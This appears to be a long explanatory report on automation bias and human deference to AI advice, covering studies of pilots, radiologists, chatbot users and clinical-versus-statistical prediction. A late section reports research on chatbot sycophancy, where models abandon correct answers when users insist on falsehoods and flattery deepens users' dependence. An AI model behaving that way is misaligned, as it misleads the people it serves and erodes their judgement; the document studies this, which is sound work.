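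Some of the 38 errors may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who sees the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes estimate 23% and then 27%, and the study had no group that made both estimates unaided. Experts made 19 of these errors with the countdown and 19 without, but time pressure made the errors larger. Experts under time pressure also moved further towards the AI's estimates overall.

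Other experiments have tested doctors on whole cases. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice made a correct diagnosis about ten times as likely. This presumably refers to odds, in which case a 50% chance of being right would rise to 91%. Wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and others in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when they saw images explaining the AI's reasoning.

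Clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) also treated patients less accurately with an inaccurate AI than they did alone. A second group, whose AI could abstain, lost less accuracy, but these clinicians were more likely to withhold treatment from patients who needed it when the AI gave no advice. They may have taken the lack of advice to mean that nothing was wrong, as Skitka's students seem to have done.

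Knowing how AI works is not enough to stop professionals from following its errors. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Some received a language model's suggestions for six cases, with serious errors planted in three. They reasoned less accurately than the doctors who received the unaltered suggestions. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

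Doctors may be misled as easily by people as by machines. Susanne Gaube and others gave doctors advice that was all written by people, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports that wrong advice made doctors significantly less accurate whichever label it carried. Skitka had concluded that automation bias is unique to automated settings, but her unaided students had no adviser, so her experiment couldn't show whether a machine's advice affects people differently from a person's. If a colleague's wrong opinion does as much harm as a machine's, the worship argument is wrong to treat following bad advice as a special attitude to machines.

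### Where does the attention go?

In 2010, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed that complacency and automation bias both come from how people divide their attention.

Suppose a pilot has to hold a course by hand while a computer monitors the engines, and she can't give both the course and the engines her full attention. At first she checks the engine gauges often. They agree with the computer every time, so each check takes her attention off steering for a moment and gives her no new information. She starts to check less often, or to glance at the gauges without really reading them. This does no harm while the computer works, so she has no reason to go back to checking. When the computer then fails, she misses a real fault that it didn't report, or acts on a false warning without looking at the gauge that would have contradicted it.

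Her behaviour is sensible until the last step. If the computer fails once in a thousand checks, and each check takes ten seconds, she will spend nearly three hours looking at gauges for each failure she catches. That is worthwhile if the failure would bring down the aircraft, but not if it would only waste a few litres of fuel. She can reason this way without admiring the computer or even having an opinion about it, which would explain how Skitka's students could think poorly of their aid and still follow it.

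It also explains why practice doesn't solve the problem. A reliable machine is almost always right, so people who practise with it learn that checking is pointless. Expertise helps a pilot read a gauge but doesn't make her look at it. Jovchevski and colleagues mention that in the 1998 pilot study the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, the opposite of what Dratsch found for wrong suggestions in mammography. Perhaps a veteran radiologist forms her own opinion of a mammogram at a glance and can compare a wrong suggestion with it, while nothing prompts a veteran pilot to look for a fault that the computer hasn't flagged. No experiment seems to have tested this directly.

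Resisting advice can also lead to errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, diagnoses suggested by language models helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. The specialists may have already known everything useful in the suggestions, or they may have ignored some correct ones.

Some of the evidence fits the attention account well. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers in the eye-tracking study of breast screening looked less often and more briefly when the AI had missed a cancer. But Sánchez notes that their gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong. Readers who had learned not to check would be expected to look less carefully at everything. The problem here seems slightly different, in that readers looked where the AI directed them in each case.

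Skitka's results also fit the account poorly. The students don't seem to have shifted the attention they saved on the gauges to steering. If they had, their steering should have improved, and it didn't. They also reported as much effort as the unaided group.

The account also started with people doing several things at once. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the research and found automation bias in people with only one task, usually a diagnosis that was hard to check. The account can be adapted to explain this. A pilot can check a gauge at a glance, but a doctor may have to redo a diagnosis from the beginning to check it, and then the machine has saved her no work. People may be tempted to skip a check because of the work it takes, whether or not another task is waiting.

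### Not looking, or looking and setting it aside

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong automation bias. In weak bias, people follow a machine's wrong instruction, or fail to act because it gave no warning, without checking contrary evidence that was easily available. In strong bias, they know about the evidence but follow the machine anyway because they think it is more likely to be right.

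Weak bias is close to complacency, and the fault, if any, is negligence. In strong bias, people give the machine's verdict more authority than their own reading of the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues think this is wrong even apart from the errors it causes, because it interferes with people's autonomy and with their duty to exercise judgement when the stakes are high. Strong bias is the closest thing in this research to what the worship argument describes.

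But people are sometimes right to trust a machine over contrary evidence. A pilot in thick cloud may feel sure that the aircraft is turning when the instruments show it flying level, and flight instructors teach students to believe the instruments. Following a machine counts as strong bias only when the evidence against it deserves more trust. Skitka's experiment met that condition because she had told the students that the gauges were always right. In a hospital, it may be much harder to tell whether the AI or the doctor's impression is the better evidence.

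Most of the experiments can't show whether people failed to check the evidence or knowingly followed the machine against it. Skitka recorded which buttons the students pressed, so a student who never looked at the gauge made the same error as one who read it and obeyed the aid anyway. Someone might also look at the gauge without taking it in. That explanation fits the pilots who remembered signs of fire that weren't there better than knowing obedience does, since they don't seem to have been aware of any evidence against the warning.

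Jovchevski and colleagues report a difference between two sets of findings by Skitka's group. When the contrary evidence was easy to see, people who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow a wrong recommendation. When the evidence took effort to find, that belief mattered much less and vigilance mattered more. So faith in computers may cause errors mainly when people already have the facts in front of them, and the ordinary tendency to save effort may explain the other errors.

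The most serious example Jovchevski and colleagues give comes from the 2003 Iraq War, when American Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The crews accepted the system's classification of the aircraft as threats even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because knowing that a system is unreliable doesn't show that a particular aircraft is friendly. Jovchevski and colleagues also say that an error doesn't count as automation bias if the operator's workload made checking unreasonable, and a crew that believes it is under attack may have no time to check.

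### How common are these errors?

Published rates of automation bias are nearly impossible to compare because studies define it so differently. Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions incorrectly, and Rosbach's pathologists had an automation bias rate of 7%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reported a rate of 0.2% in a trial of AI for diagnosing lung tissue. The first figure is a share of the cases with wrong advice, and it includes mistakes the radiologists might have made alone. The other two are shares of all cases, and they count only right answers that clinicians changed to wrong ones after seeing the AI's advice.

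The machines also made mistakes at very different rates. The AI suggestions in Dratsch's study were wrong in 30% of the main test cases, while the lung AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 diagnoses, or 2.3%. Pathologists gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 93 of those 120, but in 81 of the 93 they had also been wrong without the AI, and only 12 had changed from right to wrong. At most 39 of the 120 diagnoses can have been right without the AI, so its errors turned at least 31% of those right answers wrong. Still, the pathologists' accuracy rose across the whole trial.

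The choice of denominator matters here too, because a hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs the 0.2%, while a pathologist deciding whether to check its answer needs the 31%.

The samples in the studies above are mostly small (27 radiologists, 28 pathology experts and ten screening readers), and no patient's health depended on their answers. Lyell and Coiera found that few studies reported whether automation bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that the bias persists with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, but concludes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

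These experiments contain so many planted errors that they exaggerate the total harm. But they may understate the chance that a professional will miss any particular error, because someone who sees a machine fail in 12 cases out of 40 has much more reason to start checking than someone who sees it fail in 2 out of 100. The attention account is therefore consistent with Carr's view that complacency gets worse as machines get more reliable.

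Sánchez points out that the evidence of benefit comes from large trials and the evidence of harm from small or limited studies, and adds that this may reflect what researchers design trials to find. But some of the evidence of harm comes from real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and in 10% they gave unnecessary drugs to control the heartbeat or prevent clots.

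## Do people follow AI chatbots when they are wrong?

In experiments published by two research teams in 2026, most participants who consulted a chatbot when it was wrong gave its answer as their own, and people with access to a chatbot were more confident in their answers than people without one. A pilot who doubts a fire warning can check other gauges, but a chatbot user often has only their own reasoning to check an answer against, and may have turned to the chatbot in order to avoid reasoning.

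### Puzzles with a tempting answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

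The researchers ran three experiments and registered their predictions in advance. In the first, 121 people in a university laboratory worked on puzzles alone, while 238 could use ChatGPT (running GPT-4o, a model from 2024) as much or as little as they liked on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation.

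Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it.

Participants gave the chatbot's wrong answer in 79.8% of consultations, but many would have made the same mistake anyway, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. Across all the puzzles, a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. If it affected only the 52.8% of puzzles on which people consulted it, it led to about 27 fewer right answers per 100 consultations (14.3 ÷ 0.528). That is still a large effect, because people working alone got only 46 in 100 right.

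Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, and Shaw and Nave add AI as a System 3, outside the brain. They distinguish surrender from "cognitive offloading", in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as people do with a calculator. The term spread quickly, and Osmani (2026), in *Cognitive Surrender*, applied it to software engineers who use AI to write code. He thought most of them were slipping from offloading into surrender without noticing. He added that the phrase has older theological roots, which fits the worship argument.

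The experiments measure surrender less directly than the definition suggests. When participants consulted a chatbot that was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted it as surrender if they gave the chatbot's answer, and as offloading if they rejected it and gave the right one. Across all three experiments, 73.2% of such cases were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the other 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave a different wrong one. However, someone who carefully worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would also count as surrendering, and the puzzles often fool people who think about them. The count also leaves out people who adopted a right answer without thinking, although they surrendered just as much.

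In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) argue that Tri-System Theory, as it stands, faces significant challenges, and they prefer their own account, called System 0. The disagreement is about where AI belongs in a theory of the mind, and it makes little difference to the figures above.

### Hurry, money and temperament

In the second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. These participants consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of the puzzles, compared with 53.9% for the others, although Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to make people rely on it more. Without the chatbot, hurried people solved 32.6% of the puzzles and unhurried people 46.9%. Hurried people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% when it was right, far more than unhurried people without it, but 12.1% when it was wrong.

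The third experiment had 450 online participants. Some earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people who received neither money nor feedback. The first group also accepted slightly more of the chatbot's right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just more suspicious.

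The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. The feedback may have mattered more, since people who copy a chatbot and then learn they were wrong have a good reason to copy it less. Dietvorst's participants likewise relied less on a model after seeing its errors.

Money and feedback led people to reject more bad advice, but also improved their own reasoning, which makes the result less encouraging. On the one puzzle each participant attempted without the chatbot, 64.2% of those with money and feedback answered correctly, compared with 42.4% of those without. When the chatbot was wrong, those figures fell to 45.5% and 30.7%, drops of about 19 and 12 points.

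In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer when they consulted the chatbot. This is the opposite of the 1993 result that Lee and See describe, in which trusting people caught more of the automation's failures. But Shaw and Nave's participants answered the questionnaire after the puzzles, and someone who had just relied on a chatbot seven times might well describe themselves as trusting.

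People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers. People who enjoy hard thinking also lost less accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, but in the first experiment this seems to have been mainly because they consulted it less. When they did consult it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its errors, though the combined data from all three experiments showed them to be more resistant.

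Shaw and Nave write that surrender "is not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system with a better record may be the best thing to do. They worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred.

### Saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave did not measure how often people admitted that they didn't know an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments on this with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They picked details that people rarely write about, so that a language model would be likely to make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Participants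 could always decline to answer.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers. This time, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

Besides persuading people to guess, the AI must have led some to give up right answers they knew or would have guessed. In the later experiments, when no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of all the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. If the AI had only replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers, the share of right answers would have stayed the same.

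In three of the experiments, the researchers paid some participants ten cents for each right answer, deducted ten cents for each wrong one, and did neither when they declined to answer. Participants would therefore gain money on average by answering only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. With these payments, participants who could choose whether to consult the AI did so for about 4.5 to 4.9 of the six questions, down from about 5.3 to 5.4, and gave more right answers. In the experiment that reminded participants of the payments before every question, people with AI answered 16% of the questions correctly instead of 11%, and declined 8% instead of 2%. People without AI who faced the same payments declined 41%.

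These averages imply that a typical participant with AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions (16% right and 76% wrong), while one without it lost about 3 cents (27% right and 32% wrong). Someone who declined every question would have lost nothing. A loss of 36 cents was large relative to the base payment for taking part, which was 30 pence.

Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline to answer. Instead, money made people slightly more willing to decline, by about the same amount with or without AI. The researchers conclude that AI changes people's willingness to withhold an answer rather than their ability to.

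In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, much as AI summaries appear above search results. The answers affected participants even though they hadn't asked for them. With no money at stake, participants declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for people who saw no AI answer.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the AI was nearly always wrong, its effect can't be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what people could know at the time, and participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would get wrong. If you don't know what colour a cartoon turtle is, and a program that usually gets such things right tells you, it would be slightly odd to write "I don't know". The experiments are good evidence that people defer to AI, but they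 don't show as clearly that deferring was foolish.

### Who feels sure?

Access to a chatbot raised people's confidence in both sets of experiments. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people working alone rated their confidence at 65%, and people with the chatbot at 77%. Part of that increase was justified. The chatbot was right about half the time, so people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, five points more than people without it. Both groups were overconfident, and if the ratings can be read as expected scores, the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 20 points without the chatbot and about 26 with it. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

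The film questions produced a much larger gap. With no money at stake, people without AI rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 and got 28% of the answers right, so their confidence closely matched their accuracy. People with AI rated their confidence at 75.9 and got 10% right. In The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, Capraro said that people became "twice as confident", but their confidence was more than two and a half times as high. The headline overstates the result by leaving out that the researchers picked the questions to make the AI fail.

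The way chatbots talk may help explain this. In HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, the psychologist Clara Colombatto points out that people who give advice usually show how sure they are, and that listeners adjust their trust accordingly. Chatbots lack those cues, and Shaw and Nave instructed theirs to present its mistakes confidently.

Disagreeing with an AI, by contrast, seems to lower people's confidence. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld, published that August in *Decision Support Systems*. Each of 440 participants had a short conversation with another player, predicted how much money that player had given them, and rated their confidence in the prediction. They then saw an estimate that supposedly came from an AI, which the researchers had set above or below the prediction.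 Participants were less confident afterwards, and those who rejected the estimate lost more confidence than those who accepted it.

Much of the contrast probably arises because Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants had committed to a prediction before the AI contradicted it, whereas many people answering the film questions had no opinion for the AI to contradict. Soleimanof and Neufeld's experiment also had no group that received no advice, so some of the lost confidence may have come from being asked to think again. If the pattern holds, people who adopt a machine's answer will tend to feel sure of it, and people who keep their own will tend to doubt themselves, whichever of them is right. It is reasonable to lose some confidence when a competent adviser disagrees, though Anders might have seen Promethean shame in this.

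### Would people follow a person as readily?

Neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues included a group advised by a person, so their experiments can't show that people follow machines more readily than they follow other people. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) made that comparison in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, which asked people online to choose between two imaginary index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers, whom the researchers paid to be persuasive, also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less.

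This supports the deference claim, but people may have followed the chatbot because it argued better, rather than because it was a machine. It was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest in the outcome. Ignoring a seller's financial interest is a kind of credulity that has little to do with technology, and it would be useful to know whether people ignored the human advisers' incentives too.

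Other research, such as the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, finds that people consistently give too much weight to their own judgement and underestimate the adviser's. They may know that a source is generally good and still fail to act on it in a particular decision. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that their results conflict with a long record of people moving only about a third of the way from their own view towards the advice. The difference may arise because people discount advice once they have formed an opinion, and a chatbot often answers before they have.

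In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), participants received moral recommendations from a language model. Its advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, but absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. The paper concludes that people judge each response on its own rather than by how well the model has done before. So people notice nonsense, but they will usually miss a wrong answer that sounds sensible.

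People's expectations of AI also matter. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) describes an experiment in which people read transcripts from a game show and tried to spot the lies. A poor AI adviser made them worse at it than they were alone, partly because they expected AI to be good at the task. Once the researchers disclosed how accurate the adviser was, people did as well as they had alone. At least in this task, the excessive trust came from a false belief about the machine rather than worship of it, since people gave up that trust when they learned the truth.

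### How often does a chatbot have to be right?

Wharton Executive Education (2026) summed up the puzzle experiments as "the danger wasn't AI. It was deference to AI." But deference also produced the 25-point gain when the chatbot was right. Whether people are better off deferring depends on how often the chatbot is right, and Shaw and Nave's figures can be used to estimate how often it must be right for deferring to help.

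Suppose the chatbot is right with probability *p*. People gain 25 points when it is right and lose 15 when it is wrong, so on average access changes their accuracy by

25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 15 points.

The gain is zero when *p* is 15 ÷ 40, or 37.5% (about 36% with unrounded figures). A chatbot that is right more often than that makes people more accurate on average, even though they follow four-fifths of the wrong answers they ask for. The formula gives a gain of five points at 50%, which is roughly how often the experimental chatbot was right, and 21 points at 90%.

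The calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally serious, which is reasonable for puzzles but not for medicine. It also assumes that the questions are about as hard as these puzzles and that the chatbot's errors are about as tempting to accept. It assumes that people would consult and follow a chatbot equally often whatever its record, although people tend to become more complacent as a system becomes more reliable. Finally, it assumes that the chatbot's mistakes are unrelated to the user's own.

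The break-even point also varies a lot between experiments.

| Experiment | Gain when the chatbot is right | Loss when it is wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 25 points | 15 points | 37.5% |
| Third experiment, no money or feedback | 26 points | 12 points | 31% |
| Third experiment, money and feedback | 17 points | 19 points | 53% |
| Greubel and colleagues, choice of fund | over 20 points | almost 30 points | just under 60% |

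People who do well alone need a more accurate chatbot to benefit from one, because they gain less from its right answers and lose more from its wrong ones. With money and feedback, people solved about 63% of the puzzles with a chatbot that was right half the time, and 64% alone. The rows for the third experiment are rough, since each participant solved only one puzzle alone. Still, the worship argument's advice to trust yourself seems to suit careful people with a mediocre chatbot, but to be bad advice for careless people with a good one.

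As in the experiments on pilots and doctors, the researchers chose how often the advice was wrong. Shaw and Nave set the rate at about half, and Marcoccia and colleagues set it close to 100%, so their experiments show how readily people defer but not how much harm it does them in ordinary use. The fall from 27.5% to 9.2% is therefore not an estimate of how AI affects people's accuracy in daily life. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same film questions, all three failed on Monica's car but were often right about the rest.

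Shaw and Nave found the same pattern in all three of their experiments, but no independent team seems to have repeated their design yet. They acknowledge that their participants used the chatbot only once, for one kind of task, and that people who use AI every day might learn to catch its mistakes or come to trust it more.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

In the experiments, the researchers fixed the chatbot's answer in advance, but ordinary chatbots also respond to what the user seems to believe, a tendency called sycophancy. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 13% to 27.5% of cases when the user insisted on something false. Just asking "Are you sure?" made them change their answers 4% to 11% of the time.

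How often chatbots affirm false claims varies widely between models and ways of testing. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which researchers repeatedly gave seven models the same false statement. The most resistant model affirmed it in 0.08% of its responses and the least resistant in 12.3%.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) is closer to the puzzle experiments. Researchers gave models probability exercises and added a wrong answer to the prompt. In one version, they chose the kind of wrong answer that typical human biases would produce. Every model they tested did worse. So if a user mentions a wrong first guess at this kind of puzzle, the chatbot may be more likely to repeat it.

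This undermines the assumption that the chatbot's mistakes are unrelated to the user's. The extreme case is a chatbot that always agrees. If its user would solve 45.8% of the puzzles alone, the chatbot is also right 45.8% of the time, and the formula predicts a gain of about three points (40 × 0.458 − 15). The real gain is zero, because the user gives the same answers as before. If the agreement also makes the user more confident, they are worse off, even though the chatbot never led them into an error.

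Flattery may also make people rely on chatbots more. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) cites controlled trials by Cheng and colleagues, in which sycophantic responses increased people's dependence on the model and made them less inclined to act for the benefit of others. It also cites Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that models trained to be warmer endorsed more of their users' errors. People who depend on a flattering chatbot don't fit the worship argument neatly, because the judgement they trust too much is partly their own. Forming an opinion before consulting the chatbot would protect them from some of its mistakes, but it would be better not to share that opinion with it.

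## When is the machine's judgement better than the human's?

Machines tend to judge better than people when the task is to combine the same kinds of facts in case after case. People do better when they know something decisive that the machine doesn't, but they are often bad at telling when this is so. That weakens the worship argument's unstated premise that human judgement is the better guide.

### Clinicians and formulas

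Psychologists were comparing expert judgement with formulas before computers were common. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who also treated patients, published a book comparing two ways of making a prediction about someone from a set of facts. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts, perhaps with colleagues, and makes a judgement. In the statistical or mechanical method, an equation or another fixed rule combines them. About twenty studies had compared the two by then, on questions such as who would break parole or do well in training. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

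By 1996 there were 136 such studies. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl counted 64 in which the formula clearly won, 64 in which the two were about equal and 8 in which the people clearly won. A clear win meant a gap about as large as the difference between 50% and 60% correct. In a new preface to his book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the clinicians' share of wins at no more than 5%, which is slightly too low, since 8 out of 136 is about 6%.

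*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas had an average advantage of only about 10% over experts, and that the two tied in nearly half the studies. But the advantage held across tasks, types of expert and levels of experience. People did relatively worse when the information included an interview. This counts against the advice to keep relying on human judgement, because an interview is where one would expect a person to notice things that a formula can't. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners only, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

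*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) gives an example from parole decisions in Pennsylvania. Interviewers' ratings of prisoners had a correlation of 0.06 with what the prisoners did after release, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of broken prison rules had a correlation of 0.22. The formula was more accurate than the interviewers, but both predicted poorly, and a parole board that treated the formula as a reliable guide to any one prisoner would have trusted it too much.

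### Why adding up works

Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, found that the formula doesn't even need to be a good one. A linear model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past cases. In "The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making" (1979), Dawes compared those with cruder models, including some that gave every fact the same weight. These are some of the correlations he reported between predictions and outcomes:

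| What was predicted | Human judges | Model of the judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tried on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students, Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

To build a "model of the judges", researchers worked out how much weight each judge seemed to give each fact, then applied those weights mechanically. The model uses no information that the judge lacks, and it repeats the judge's mistakes about what matters. It still does better than the judge because it treats every case the same way. A person who is tired, or who has just read three excellent applications, may give the same file a different mark.

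Consistency explains only part of the gap, since equal weights did better still. Presumably the judges also gave too much weight to some facts and too little to others. The exact weights matter little, because good grades and good test scores tend to go together, so most sensible weightings rank applicants in much the same order. Weights fitted to a small sample also reflect chance patterns in it, which is probably why equal weights beat them in two of the three rows.

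Dawes thought that people are good at choosing which facts matter and bad at adding them up. One of his formulas predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Of 42 couples who kept a record, all 12 of the unhappy ones argued more often than they had sex, and only 2 of the 30 happy ones did. Even this formula leaves a good deal to human judgement, because a person had to choose which two things to count.

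Not all of this applies to chatbots. A formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, but a language model may not, and some models abandon a correct answer when the user insists on a wrong one. The case for trusting a chatbot over a person therefore has to rest on its knowledge and reasoning rather than its consistency.

### The broken leg

Meehl gave the best-known example of when human judgement should override a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you then learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would disregard the formula, despite its good record, because that record is based on people who could walk to the cinema.

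A broken leg is easy to confirm and strongly affects whether someone goes out. According to the biographical article *Paul Meehl*, Meehl argued that mental health professionals rarely have such clear information, and so can rarely, if ever, justify setting aside a valid formula. A parole interviewer's feeling that a prisoner is truly sorry is not this kind of information, because the interviewer may be wrong about the remorse, and remorse may have little to do with reoffending.

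A very large No Entry sign, like those near Milton Keynes, does qualify.

The disagreement between Meehl and his critics is therefore mostly about how common broken-leg cases are, in which a person knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. A defender of human judgement can fairly object that many of Meehl's experts worked from a file, whereas a manager or a judge meets the person and hears things that no formula includes. If those things are useful, people who overrule a machine at work should do better than the machine. Economists have tested this for managers and judges, and have run a related experiment on radiologists.

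### Overruling the machine at work

For "Discretion in Hiring" (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that hired people for low-skilled service jobs. Applicants took a test that rated them green, yellow or red, and managers could follow the ratings or not. New workers stayed about 15% longer once the companies had introduced the test. The researchers also looked for exceptions, such as a manager hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available. If managers were noticing something relevant that the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed at least as long. Their hires left sooner. The managers may have cared about something other than how long people stayed, but the researchers found no sign that the exceptions led to more productive workers.

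Bail decisions are harder to study. An American judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may see an algorithm's estimate of the risk and can override it. If the judge jails someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns how that person would have behaved on release. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang addressed this problem in "Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" (2023) by comparing strict and lenient judges. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so both kinds of judge see similar defendants, and the lenient judges' records help show what defendants jailed by strict judges would have done if released.

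They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% made fairer and more accurate decisions than the algorithm. These judges seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to have overreacted less to dramatic events. The advice to hold on to human judgement was therefore good for about one judge in ten, but the others may have been just as confident.

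Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, in "Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence" (2023), had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions, and sometimes they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. The history improved their accuracy, but on average the predictions didn't, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although its predictions were based on the same X-ray and would often be right or wrong for the same reasons as their own.

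The AI's predictions helped when it was confident and did harm when it was unsure. This helps reconcile the result with Dratsch's mammography experiment, in which radiologists followed many wrong suggestions. A radiologist can give too little weight to a good prediction and too much to a doubtful one. Lee and See would call this poor resolution, rather than too much or too little trust overall. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually give each case to the AI alone or a radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist using the AI.

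A person can have useful information that the machine lacks, such as the patient's history. But somebody could type that history into the machine, and newer medical systems prompt for it. The same is true of many other such facts, so this human advantage will probably shrink.

### What a reviewer has to get right

Suppose a machine is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a person reviews every one. The reviewer corrects 40 of the machine's errors but changes 60 of its correct answers to wrong ones. The result is 900 + 40 − 60 = 880 correct answers, 20 fewer than without the review.

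This reviewer has some skill, correcting 40% of the wrong answers and spoiling fewer than 7% of the right ones. But right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so the reviewer has many more chances to spoil an answer than to correct one.

The general rule is that review improves accuracy only if it repairs more answers than it spoils. If the machine is right with probability *p*, and the reviewer repairs a share *r* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its correct answers, the average change per case is

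(1 − *p*)*r* − *ps*.

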